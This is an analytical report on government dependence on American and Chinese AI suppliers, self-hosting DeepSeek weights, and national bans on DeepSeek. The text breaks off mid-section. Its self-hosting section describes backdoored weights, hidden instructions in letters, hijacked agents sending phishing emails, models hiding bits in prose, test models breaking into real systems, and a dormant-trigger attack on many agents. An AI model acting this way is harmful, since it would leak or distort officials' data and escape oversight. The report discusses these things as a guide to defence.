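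People still dispute whether Microsoft blocked the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his account because of them. Microsoft's president replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That denial is about the court as a whole, so it could be true even if Khan lost his account. A Microsoft spokesperson had told heise online that the company was in contact with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official".

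Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more specific when British MPs questioned him in February 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he says that the court itself decided to end Khan's access in response to the sanctions. One MP objected that Khan would hardly have given up his account by choice. Milward answered that the court can switch its own users' access on and off, as Parliament's IT service can. The court declined to comment to heise online, so it remains unclear how freely it made the decision, but either way the US sanctions led to Khan losing his email account.

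Milward also gave the best argument against worrying too much. He said technology is one of America's greatest exports, and a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon go out of business. He added that Microsoft's contracts promise to defend government customers in American courts, and that it sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. These measures protect customers from a supplier's arbitrary decisions, but they offer less protection from a government prepared to hurt its own exporters, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic four months later.

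### The Pentagon's distrust of an American supplier

The US government has treated dependence on an American AI company as a security risk. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In a later dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

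Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

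The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its own models. The judges only had to find that the Pentagon had good enough reasons to worry that Anthropic might misuse that ability, not that it would. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

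A ministry outside the United States could make the same argument about any hosted model. It has more reason to, since it can't summon the company's executives or change the laws that govern them, and it must also consider what the US government might order the company to do.

### Beijing's choice between openness and control

China has so far let its companies give away their best models, but officials have discussed ending this. Reuters reported in July that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended meetings about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to three people familiar with the talks (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the talks covered both closed and open models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones.

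The report also describes a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay inside China or remain unpublished. The proposal was advice, but it suggests how a restriction could work.

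*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) argued that Beijing had not decided whether to restrict them. Some observers took Xi Jinping's call for "open source and openness" in a July speech as a promise that the free models would keep coming. Webster points out that the phrase comes from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models, and that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. China's rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight.

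Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. China benefits considerably from free models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American rivals. They also suit companies that can't get enough chips to serve every user themselves.

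He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the practice, because China already watches its internet closely and few individuals could afford the hardware that the best models need. He thinks China is more likely to end it over a model that could be used against Chinese computer networks. In Shen's article, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly predicts that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. This danger is a more convincing reason for Beijing to change its mind than fear of dissidents, but neither writer can say how capable a model would have to be.

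China published draft export rules on 16 October that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and require licences for other technologies. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

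The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public is also exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry could therefore keep using the weights it already has, but it might get future models only as a hosted service. That would be the worst outcome for a cautious government, because it might be unable to get new models to run on its own computers and be left with a service that sends its letters to China.

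### Comparing American and Chinese suppliers

| Lever | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Microsoft has done it to foreign customers | DeepSeek's terms allow it | None |
| Blocking countries or owners | Anthropic's ownership rule; the June 2026 order | DeepSeek promises no country continued service | None |
| Altering a hosted model | Possible | Possible | None |
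| Stricter licences for new versions | Meta's terms for Llama 4 | Some large commercial users must negotiate | Normally none |
| Withholding new weights | Usual for the best models | Under discussion | None, but they fall behind |
| Restricting chips and cloud services | Strong, because most countries rely on American suppliers | Weaker outside China | Can stop rented machines; makes owned ones hard to replace |

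The American column contains more cases of suppliers and officials using these powers, but that doesn't prove that Americans are more willing to use them. American companies run much of the world's cloud computing and sell access to the most capable models, so they have more customers to cut off. Their disputes also end up in newspapers, courts and parliamentary hearings. If a Chinese company quietly dropped a foreign customer on official advice, the public might never hear of it.

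A customer that is cut off can keep using DeepSeek weights it has already downloaded, but it can't keep using Claude. An American supplier's customers, however, can take a dispute to court. Nayara went to a court in its own country, and Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon. A ministry that uses DeepSeek's hosted service has neither advantage, because it holds no copy of the model and would have to argue its case under Chinese law.

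## What self-hosting solves and what it leaves open

A ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines no longer has to trust DeepSeek's servers. It still has to trust the weights, and it takes over the job of protecting the system that runs them. How much safer it is depends mostly on what it connects the model to.

### Three set-ups for the same weights

The most cautious set-up is to run the model on a machine with no network connection. An official carries letters to it on a disk, the model summarises them, and the official carries the summaries back. Without a connection, the model can't send data back to its developer, even if someone built a backdoor into its weights for that purpose.

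A backdoor could still make the model omit a complaint from a summary. The model could still repeat the Chinese government's position when it answers in Chinese, and a hidden instruction in a letter could still distort its summary. But the damage would be limited to the text the official takes away. In theory, that text could also contain hidden information. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which models hid 32 bits in ordinary-looking prose, and the intended reader recovered them 87% of the time. That is only about four characters, and the reader would first have to obtain the summary.

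The main weakness of an isolated machine is that it's inconvenient, so an official who has to queue for one may paste a letter into DeepSeek's app instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

A chat server on the ministry's internal network is more practical, because staff can open a web page and paste in a letter. The weights behave as they would on the isolated machine, but more people rely on them, so one fault affects more letters. The server also gathers those letters in one place. If it keeps a history, a careless administrator could expose it to the internet, as DeepSeek did with one of its databases. Some chat software also saves notes from earlier conversations for the model to use, and a false note from one conversation can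 distort the answers another official receives.

Unless the ministry blocks outbound connections, an internal server may be able to reach the internet like any other office computer, and the software that runs the model may check for updates or report usage statistics. Blocking those connections makes the server nearly as safe against leaks to the outside as the isolated machine.

The third set-up is an agent that can search case files, browse the web and send email. Its internet access lets any hidden or hijacked behaviour reach outside the ministry, wherever the weights are stored. American models carry this risk too. Matsuoka reproduces figures from the US government's hijacking tests of September 2025, in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss tried to send phishing emails in 48% of the relevant trials, the same rate as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

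| Fear | Isolated machine | Internal chat server, outbound connections blocked | Agent with tools and internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the country | Only if a person carries it out | Only through staff, contractors or a break-in | Still possible through the agent itself |
| Hidden backdoor | Can distort text | Can distort text for the whole ministry | Can distort text and take actions |
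| Security flaws and political slant | Slant and poor code remain; hijacking can only spoil text | Same, for more users | Slant remains; hijacking becomes serious |
| Loss of supply | The copy keeps working; new versions and spare chips may not arrive | Same | Same, and outside services the agent relies on may also stop |

Self-hosting deals well with concerns about data in the first two columns and with the risk of a sudden cut-off in all three, but it doesn't change the model's weights. For summarising letters, the chat server is probably the best compromise, because staff can use it without going to the basement and the model doesn't need to be able to send email.

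### Judging the whole system

Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argues that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the same weights may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous in an agent with an administrator's password. He identifies six places where harmful behaviour can be located, each requiring a different remedy.

| Place | How harmful behaviour gets there | What removes it |
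|---|---|---|
| The weights, or a small add-on to them | Training, or tampering after release | Replacing them with a trusted copy |
| Saved memory and document collections | Someone adds a false record | Rebuilding them from records of known origin |
| The agent software's settings and extensions | A bad update, plugin or change of settings | Restoring the settings, removing the extension and changing passwords |
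| Templates and settings that come with the model | Someone alters the download | Reinstalling from a trusted source |
| A letter, email or web page the model is reading | The sender writes it in | Clearing the conversation and setting the document aside |
| Ordinary program code in the download | Someone hides malware in it | Rebuilding the machine |

A foreign developer could use the weights, templates or program code in its download. The other three places depend mostly on the ministry's own software and on the people who write to the ministry. If the ministry replaced a Chinese model with an American one after seeing a strange summary, a false record in its document collection would remain.

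Matsuoka also sets out what has to happen before a hidden behaviour can leak a secret:

leak = S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all five conditions must hold:

- S: the model can reach the secret.
- T: something triggers the behaviour.
- A: the model has the authority to act.
- E: an outbound route is open.
- R: someone on the outside can receive and read the result.

The ministry can't rule out T, because it doesn't know what the trigger would be, but it can control S, A and E with ordinary security measures. On the isolated machine, E is false for anything the model might do by itself, so this kind of leak fails whatever the weights contain. This is the best argument for judging the system as a whole, since a competent administrator can answer the questions about the network even though nobody can answer the one about the weights.

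Models can also cause harm without any backdoor. Matsuoka describes a review that Anthropic published in July 2026, covering 141,006 test runs in which its models attempted hacking exercises. In six of those runs, the models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with a partner. A ministry that writes "do not contact outside addresses" in its agent's instructions would also be relying on what the model is told, which does not block the connection.

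The worst case in Matsuoka's analysis is an attack on many organisations at once, in which a shared signal activates a dormant rule in widely used agents and the agents destroy data faster than their owners can restore it. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, and some real incidents resemble individual stages, but he found no public case of the full sequence in the evidence he reviewed. He also warns that good evidence for each step shows that the sequence is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out or how likely it is.

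Matsuoka also says that a model's national origin is not a technical risk category. He is right about choosing protections. Blocking a model's network connection works equally well whether the model comes from Hangzhou or California, and a ministry that relaxed its rules for a friendly country's model would be making a mistake. But his list of things to check includes confidence in the developer, and the risk that a government will pressure the developer can reasonably lower that confidence.

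### Protections and their limits

The easiest protection against malware in the download is a safe file format. Python's older "pickle" format can contain hidden code that runs when the file is opened. Newer formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain numbers with labels, so opening the file can't start a program. The format doesn't make the weights themselves safer, though, and a download may include separate scripts that need their own check.

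A ministry should also check the file's fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. If it matches the one the developer published, nobody altered the file on the way. A match doesn't prove that the developer's original was clean. Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025, an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into an official release of an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. A fingerprint check would have passed it because the instruction was already in the official release. The attack failed only because the attacker's code contained a syntax error.

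Compressed models are also hard to check by fingerprint. Many organisations download a copy that a stranger has already shrunk to fit cheaper hardware. Compression changes the fingerprint, so a ministry can't use it to tell whether the copy was also tampered with. It would be safer to download the developer's original, check its fingerprint, and compress it in-house.

Limiting outbound connections is the strongest protection against leaks because it works even if no one understands the model. The administrator blocks all connections except those to a short list of addresses. But an agent that sends email needs an open route, and data could leak through any permitted address. Matsuoka recommends that no agent have free access to both secrets and the outside. The ministry could let one agent read the letters and draft replies, and have a separate, simple program send only the drafts an official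 has approved.

In an experiment on a self-spreading attack against agents, a technical barrier worked better than written warnings. Running the agents in a closed-off environment cut the attack's success rate to zero, while the most specific written warning only cut it from 65% to 37%. But the agent software left the closed-off environment off by default, and none of the 82 public configurations that the same researchers examined had switched it on.

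An agent should have only the permissions its job requires. One that answers letters about pensions needs to read pension files, but it doesn't need to read medical files or delete anything. A separate program should enforce these limits with fixed rules, since a hijacked model might ignore rules that exist only in its instructions. Such restrictions make the agent less useful. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 67% of a standard set of office tasks, and staff would have to do the rest.

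Logs let the ministry find out what went wrong. They should record what the model read, what it tried to do and which addresses it contacted, and be stored where the model can't change them. But logs help only if someone reads them, and a full log contains copies of citizens' letters, which the ministry also has to protect.

An official also couldn't tell from network logs that a summary had left out a complaint. The official would have to compare some summaries with the original letters. Suppose a backdoor spoils one summary in a thousand. If the official checks 300 summaries at random, the chance of finding at least one spoiled summary is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Checking 3,000 raises it to 95%. An official who finds one might still take it for an ordinary mistake, so it's worth recording what the omitted passages have in common.

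Independent testing is more useful for a self-hosted model than for a hosted one, because the self-hosted model stays the same after the test. Testing can also be fairly quick. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. The ministry should still test its own set-up, including the compressed weights and the agent software, since either can change how the model behaves. The ministry also has to supply its own filters.

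Testers need to try attacks designed for the specific defence they are testing. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, many of which had reportedly stopped almost every attack in their original tests. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Scans for backdoors have a similar weakness, since the evidence that the best scanner works comes mainly from one simple kind of trigger.

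### Retraining a model to remove censorship

Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can retrain a model to change how it answers political questions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 this way in February 2025 and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence.

Experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise questions on those topics and used it to select about 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained R1 on factual answers to them, with reasoning included. In Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the retrained model answered sensitive questions that R1 had avoided, and it scored about the same as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

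This shows that a user doesn't have to accept the political slant in a set of weights. But the method targets only topics that someone thought to list. A subject that became sensitive later, or a slant expressed through emphasis instead of refusal, could remain. It would not find a backdoor or fix the weaker code that CrowdStrike found when prompts mentioned groups Beijing dislikes. The ministry would also be replacing DeepSeek's choices with those of Perplexity, another foreign company, though these might suit it better.

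Compressing a model can undo some of the retraining that removed its political censorship. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for subjects that several models refuse to discuss. They found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 was largely free of political refusals, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. A ministry short of money will probably run a compressed model, so it should repeat the political tests after compression.

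Some of the censorship may come from the makers' services rather than the weights. *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article on India's options, describes an informal experiment in which Chinese open-weight models gave mostly neutral answers when other companies hosted them, but censored ones through their makers' services. That suggests that the makers add their own filters, which self-hosting alone would remove. However, CrowdStrike saw R1's raw weights refuse requests with no outside filter, so the ministry can't assume that all the censorship is in the service.

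### What self-hosting costs

Each weight in an AI model usually occupies 16 bits at full precision, but compression can reduce this to 4 bits, or half a byte. A compressed model with a trillion weights then takes up 500 GB. A common type of AI chip has 80 GB of memory, so seven chips could just hold the weights, with 60 GB left over. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and manufacturers usually put eight such chips in a server, so eight is the practical minimum.

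If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, running eight all year costs about $140,000 (8 × $2 × 8,760 hours). This excludes staff, and electricity if the ministry runs the machines itself.

| Model size | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips | Yearly cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 billion weights | 52.5 GB | 1 | $17,520 |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | 8 | $140,160 |
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 24 (three full servers) | $420,480 |

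The $2 price is an assumption, and actual quotes depend on the chip, the country and the length of the contract. At $4 an hour, every figure in the last column doubles. Adding a second server, to keep the service running when the first one breaks, doubles them again. A ministry that rents the eight chips for only 2,000 office hours a year would pay $32,000 at the $2 price.

These sums are modest for a large ministry. If it receives 5,000 letters a day, $140,000 a year comes to less than eight cents a letter. The engineers who keep the server running may well cost more than the chips. For a small ministry with fifty letters a day, the same server would cost almost eight dollars a letter, and a smaller model would make more sense. Many countries don't have suitable chips to rent at all. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, they usually have to choose between running limited models on ordinary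 servers and sending data to a provider abroad.

Renting chips from a foreign cloud company saves the ministry from buying hardware but removes some of the protection of self-hosting. The company's government may be able to demand the letters, and the company can suspend the account. Unlike a customer of a closed model, though, the ministry can take its copy of the weights to another cloud. A cut-off would then disrupt its work for only days or weeks, as long as it has kept a copy of the weights and its own data somewhere else.

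In June 2026, less than two weeks after the American order against Anthropic's newest models, India asked Washington for protection against sudden cut-offs. According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, wanted reliable long-term access before building models such as Claude into public infrastructure. American officials offered assurances of consistent access for trusted partners. Such assurances are useful, but a government that hosts a model itself doesn't need them until the hardware wears out.

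### India's plan to host DeepSeek

India tried self-hosting as national policy within days of R1's release. Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025) reports that on 30 January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that Indian servers would soon host DeepSeek and that teams had already worked out how many servers they needed. He reasoned that hosting an open model in India would deal with the privacy problem, according to Oneindia's *IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw On China's DeepSeek*.

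The Indian government made the announcement after banning more than 300 Chinese apps on security grounds, as China Media Project points out. The two policies are consistent if its objection is to Chinese companies holding Indian data.

Private companies moved first. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, launched a chatbot called myShakti on 4 February 2025, running DeepSeek's model entirely on servers in India, and says its team built the service in four days (Yotta, 2025). The chatbot used 128 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Outlook Business' *Hiranandani’s Yotta starts AI chatbot by deploying DeepSeek on Indian servers*. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.2 million a year. A service for the general public needs much more computing power than a ministry's letter summariser. Krutrim, another Indian AI company, also put DeepSeek models on its cloud, as CIOL's *Yotta Unveils ‘myShakti’,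 India’s First DeepSeek-Powered Chatbot* reports.

It's unclear whether the government ever opened its own DeepSeek service, but the idea behind the plan became normal practice. In November 2026 Krishnan told reporters that the government was using open-weight models internally so that "data does not leak out of the country", though he didn't name the models (webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026).

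Krishnan was answering questions about Sarvam, a start-up that receives government support to build Indian models. That month, Sarvam had launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and other open-weight models running on chips in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes people's anger that a champion of Indian AI independence was selling access to Chinese models. Sarvam replied that it had used subsidised chips only to train its own model and had paid for Token Factory's chips itself. Krishnan accepted this and found no misuse of public support.

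For a customer, Token Factory is still a hosted service, although the host is Indian. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), its software runs the model, sends each request to an available chip, and stores reusable parts of earlier prompts so that the model doesn't have to process them again. DeepSeek is not involved in the hosting, but a ministry would have to ask Sarvam how long it keeps those stored parts and who can read them.

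Keeping data in the country doesn't keep it secret. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that criminals now sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that host AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte. The stolen data can include passwords for software systems and the network addresses of banks' core computers. They add that India has no mature security standard for such hosts. Their article is an opinion piece and gives little detail about the thefts.

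Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found in October 2026 that India was building computing capacity faster than it could use it, even at subsidised prices, so India needs more than extra chips. The subsidy includes a 40% discount on chips, which would bring the $140,000 server down to about $84,000 for those who qualify.

### Whether self-hosting is enough

*Let's make China work for us, securely* makes the most direct case for self-hosting. It argues that a Chinese model on Indian hardware may leave India more independent than an American model accessed through an API, because the American company handles every request and can cut off service at any time. The Chinese developer is no more involved than a textbook author is when someone abroad reads the book. The article recommends that regulators look at where data flows, who controls the machines and what records exist, instead of where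 the weights come from.

The textbook comparison works well for data and sudden cut-offs, because an author can't see who is reading or take the book back. It works less well for content, because a reader can check a textbook page by page and nobody can do that with weights. Experiments have shown that backdoors can be planted in the weights themselves, contrary to the article's claim that an open-weight model has no special backdoor because it is only a set of numbers. The article responds to this research by saying that closed models could have the same problem, which is true but doesn't make the open one safer.

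Others think a model's origin matters even when it runs on domestic machines. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that India's government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign companies' most advanced ones. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in the week of Token Factory's launch that foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Sarvam was itself selling foreign models, but a company can use Chinese weights now and still worry that India won't be able to make its own models later.

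The American order of October 2026 goes further than India has by requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and related services. Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) cites national security and possible data transfers to China as the reasons. The worry about transfers is well founded for DeepSeek's app, but it can't justify removing a copy of the model from an isolated machine. Only a concern about the weights themselves or about future dependence could justify that.

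For most ministries, future dependence is the better of the two arguments because it holds even if no one has hidden anything in the model. Supporters of self-hosting largely accept it. *Let’s make China work for us, securely* predicts that Beijing will restrict its leading models, possibly within 18 months, and notes that China freely exported gallium and germanium until they became strategically important. It concludes that India should build the capacity to run and adapt models while the weights are still available.

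It also acknowledges that open weights don't end India's dependence on American chips. American firms design every AI chip that runs models in India, and the article's only near-term answer is to stay on reasonably good terms with Washington. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) adds that India also depends on foreign software. A ministry that self-hosts a Chinese model to avoid American control over models will probably still run it on American chips.

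Whether the remaining risk in the weights is acceptable depends on the job. If a ministry uses a model to summarize letters, staff can check the summaries against the originals, and a bad summary rarely does lasting harm, so a small chance of a backdoor is tolerable. The same chance would be much harder to accept in software that helps aim a weapon or run a power grid, where a disaster might be the first sign of a problem. That is a reason to demand more evidence about any model in those roles, including an American one, and to let it do less without a person's approval.

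## Official bans and how far each one reaches

Restrictions on DeepSeek range from Italy's, which stopped the company from handling Italians' data, to an American order that also covers other companies' software built with DeepSeek's models. The Italian restriction would allow the ministry's self-hosted letter summariser, but the American order would probably prohibit it. Officials who want to copy another country's ban need to know exactly what it covers.

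### What a restriction can cover

The narrowest kind of ban removes an app from a country's app stores. People who already have the app can often keep using it, and the website may stay open. A device ban applies to phones and computers that the government issues. It stops an official from pasting a citizen's letter into DeepSeek on a work computer, but not on a personal phone. A ban on all official use covers both because it applies to government work on any device.

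Government purchasing rules work well for closed models, which always come with a contract, but an agency could download DeepSeek's free weights without buying anything. Some rules also cover models derived from a banned one. The widest restrictions apply to private citizens and companies. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one in January 2025, a bill to ban US imports of Chinese AI technology. It might have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, but Congress did not pass it.

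Most governments chose to restrict official devices or official use.

| Place | Date | What the restriction covers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data; the app also left Italian stores | DeepSeek gave the regulator inadequate answers about its use of personal data |
| Taiwan | 3 February 2025 | Official use, including in state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Data could leak to China |
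| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea (ministries) | 6 February 2025 | Access from government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| South Korea (app stores) | February to 28 April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Failure to meet Korean privacy rules |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | The Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
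| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in the state administration | Weak data protection and the Chinese state's power to demand data |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | 31 January, 10 February and 11 February 2025 | State devices, and in New York and Virginia also state networks | Chinese surveillance and data collection |
| India's finance ministry | 29 January 2025 | AI tools on office devices, with ChatGPT and DeepSeek both named | Government documents could lose their confidentiality |
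| China | Since August 2023 | AI services offered to the Chinese public, including foreign ones | Compliance with Chinese rules on content, security and data |

Only one restriction in the table, the one on Korean downloads, is known to have ended. The ministries had blocked DeepSeek separately, so the app's return to the stores did not restore access on their computers. Germany has no national ban. The commissioner's report required Apple and Google to consider removing the app but left the decision to them.

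Italy's regulator also blocked an American company's model, ChatGPT, over privacy at the end of March 2023. It let ChatGPT return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. DeepSeek told the same regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which left the regulator little room to negotiate changes.

The Czech restriction is unusually clear about model weights. It follows a warning from the national cybersecurity agency that covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces but exempts its open models if they run locally, can be inspected and don't contact DeepSeek's servers. The agency was mainly worried about data reaching China, and a local copy doesn't send any there. Australia's wording is vaguer, since DeepSeek "products" could include downloaded weights.

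The scope of the Indian finance ministry's rule also fits the concern behind it. The ministry worried that staff would put confidential documents into outside AI tools. This could happen with any company's chatbot, so the rule named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The concern does not apply to a model running on the government's own servers.

American states acted more than a year before the federal order. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes Virginia's executive order. State employees may not use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors may not use it on equipment the state owns or leases, and nobody may use it over the state's wireless networks. The order therefore covers a visitor who opens the app on a state office's Wi-Fi, but not a contractor who enters state documents into it on a company laptop at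 home. Bills in Georgia and Kansas proposed to bar other Chinese AI models from state devices as well.

Virginia's reasons for banning DeepSeek include access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data and the ease of jailbreaking the model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The ease of jailbreaking is a poor reason for a device ban, since few state employees would try to jailbreak a chatbot at work.

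### China's limits on foreign models

China restricts foreign AI services more tightly than most Western governments restrict DeepSeek. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator can have it blocked. ChatGPT is unavailable in mainland China without a way around the national firewall, partly because OpenAI chooses not to offer its services there.

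The same rules exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore run Meta's Llama on its own servers to summarise its letters. It would have more trouble building a public chatbot on Llama, because a technical standard from February 2024 specifies that companies building public services on someone else's base model should use one registered with the authorities. In practice, this favours Chinese models.

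China thus has its own rule about derivatives, but it applies to what the public can use. Beijing mainly aims to control what a chatbot tells people, so an internal copy of a foreign model worries it less than a public service does. Its rules therefore serve a very different purpose from an American order about government computers.

### The American order and the law behind it

Until 2026, American civilian agencies mostly decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then set a single rule for all of them, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Such an order bars the government from buying a supplier's products and requires their removal from government systems.

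DHS used a power granted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of a 2017 directive that barred executive agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Congress wanted a regular procedure for such cases, so it set up an interagency council to review risky suppliers.

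Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the steps for issuing an order. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. Based on that recommendation, DHS can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

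The intelligence director's office issued the first order under the law in 2025, against the software company Acronis AG. The order took effect on 11 July, but the office did not publish it until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The delay was longer for the DeepSeek order, which is dated 24 July 2026. DHS published it on 20 October in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. Johnson dates the order to 26 June, but TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* also puts it in late July.

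The DHS order to remove DeepSeek applies to civilian agencies of the executive branch, such as the Department of Agriculture. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order does not cover those agencies' national security systems or the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. A law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

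Agencies have to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and the ban also covers lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. They also have to remove the company's products from their systems "immediately" or ask for an exception. The order encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep better logs, restrict data exfiltration and flag unusual activity until they finish. These steps would also protect an agency from a hijacked American model.

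An American company that does no federal work can keep using DeepSeek. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not ban use by private businesses or individuals. Under the 2018 law's federal regulations (eCFR), an organisation outside the federal government must exclude or remove a product only if it is a federal contractor or subcontractor covered by the order. A state government could keep a DeepSeek model unless its own rules forbid it.

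### Exceptions that may have expired

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on its essential work, and propose other protections if it has any. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. Johnson describes the deadline differently, as 60 days' advance notice.

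Bot Mutiny notes that DHS does not explain how to count the 60 days from the July date. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis by an automated news site, calculates that 60 days from 24 July would end on 22 September, 27 days before DHS filed the notice for publication. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a software vendor that first heard of it in October might have been too late to ask a federal customer to apply for an exception.

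Under a literal reading of the American order, CAISI would have to delete DeepSeek's weights or get an exception from CISA, because it belongs to a civilian department and runs the weights in its tests. CAISI would have a good case for an exception, since testing foreign models is its job, but a ministry abroad that copies the order should write an exemption for testing into its own version.

### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

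The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Stochastic Parrot found that its six pages never define "implementations" or use the word "weights". How far the phrase reaches is therefore a matter of interpretation, and some cases are much easier than others:

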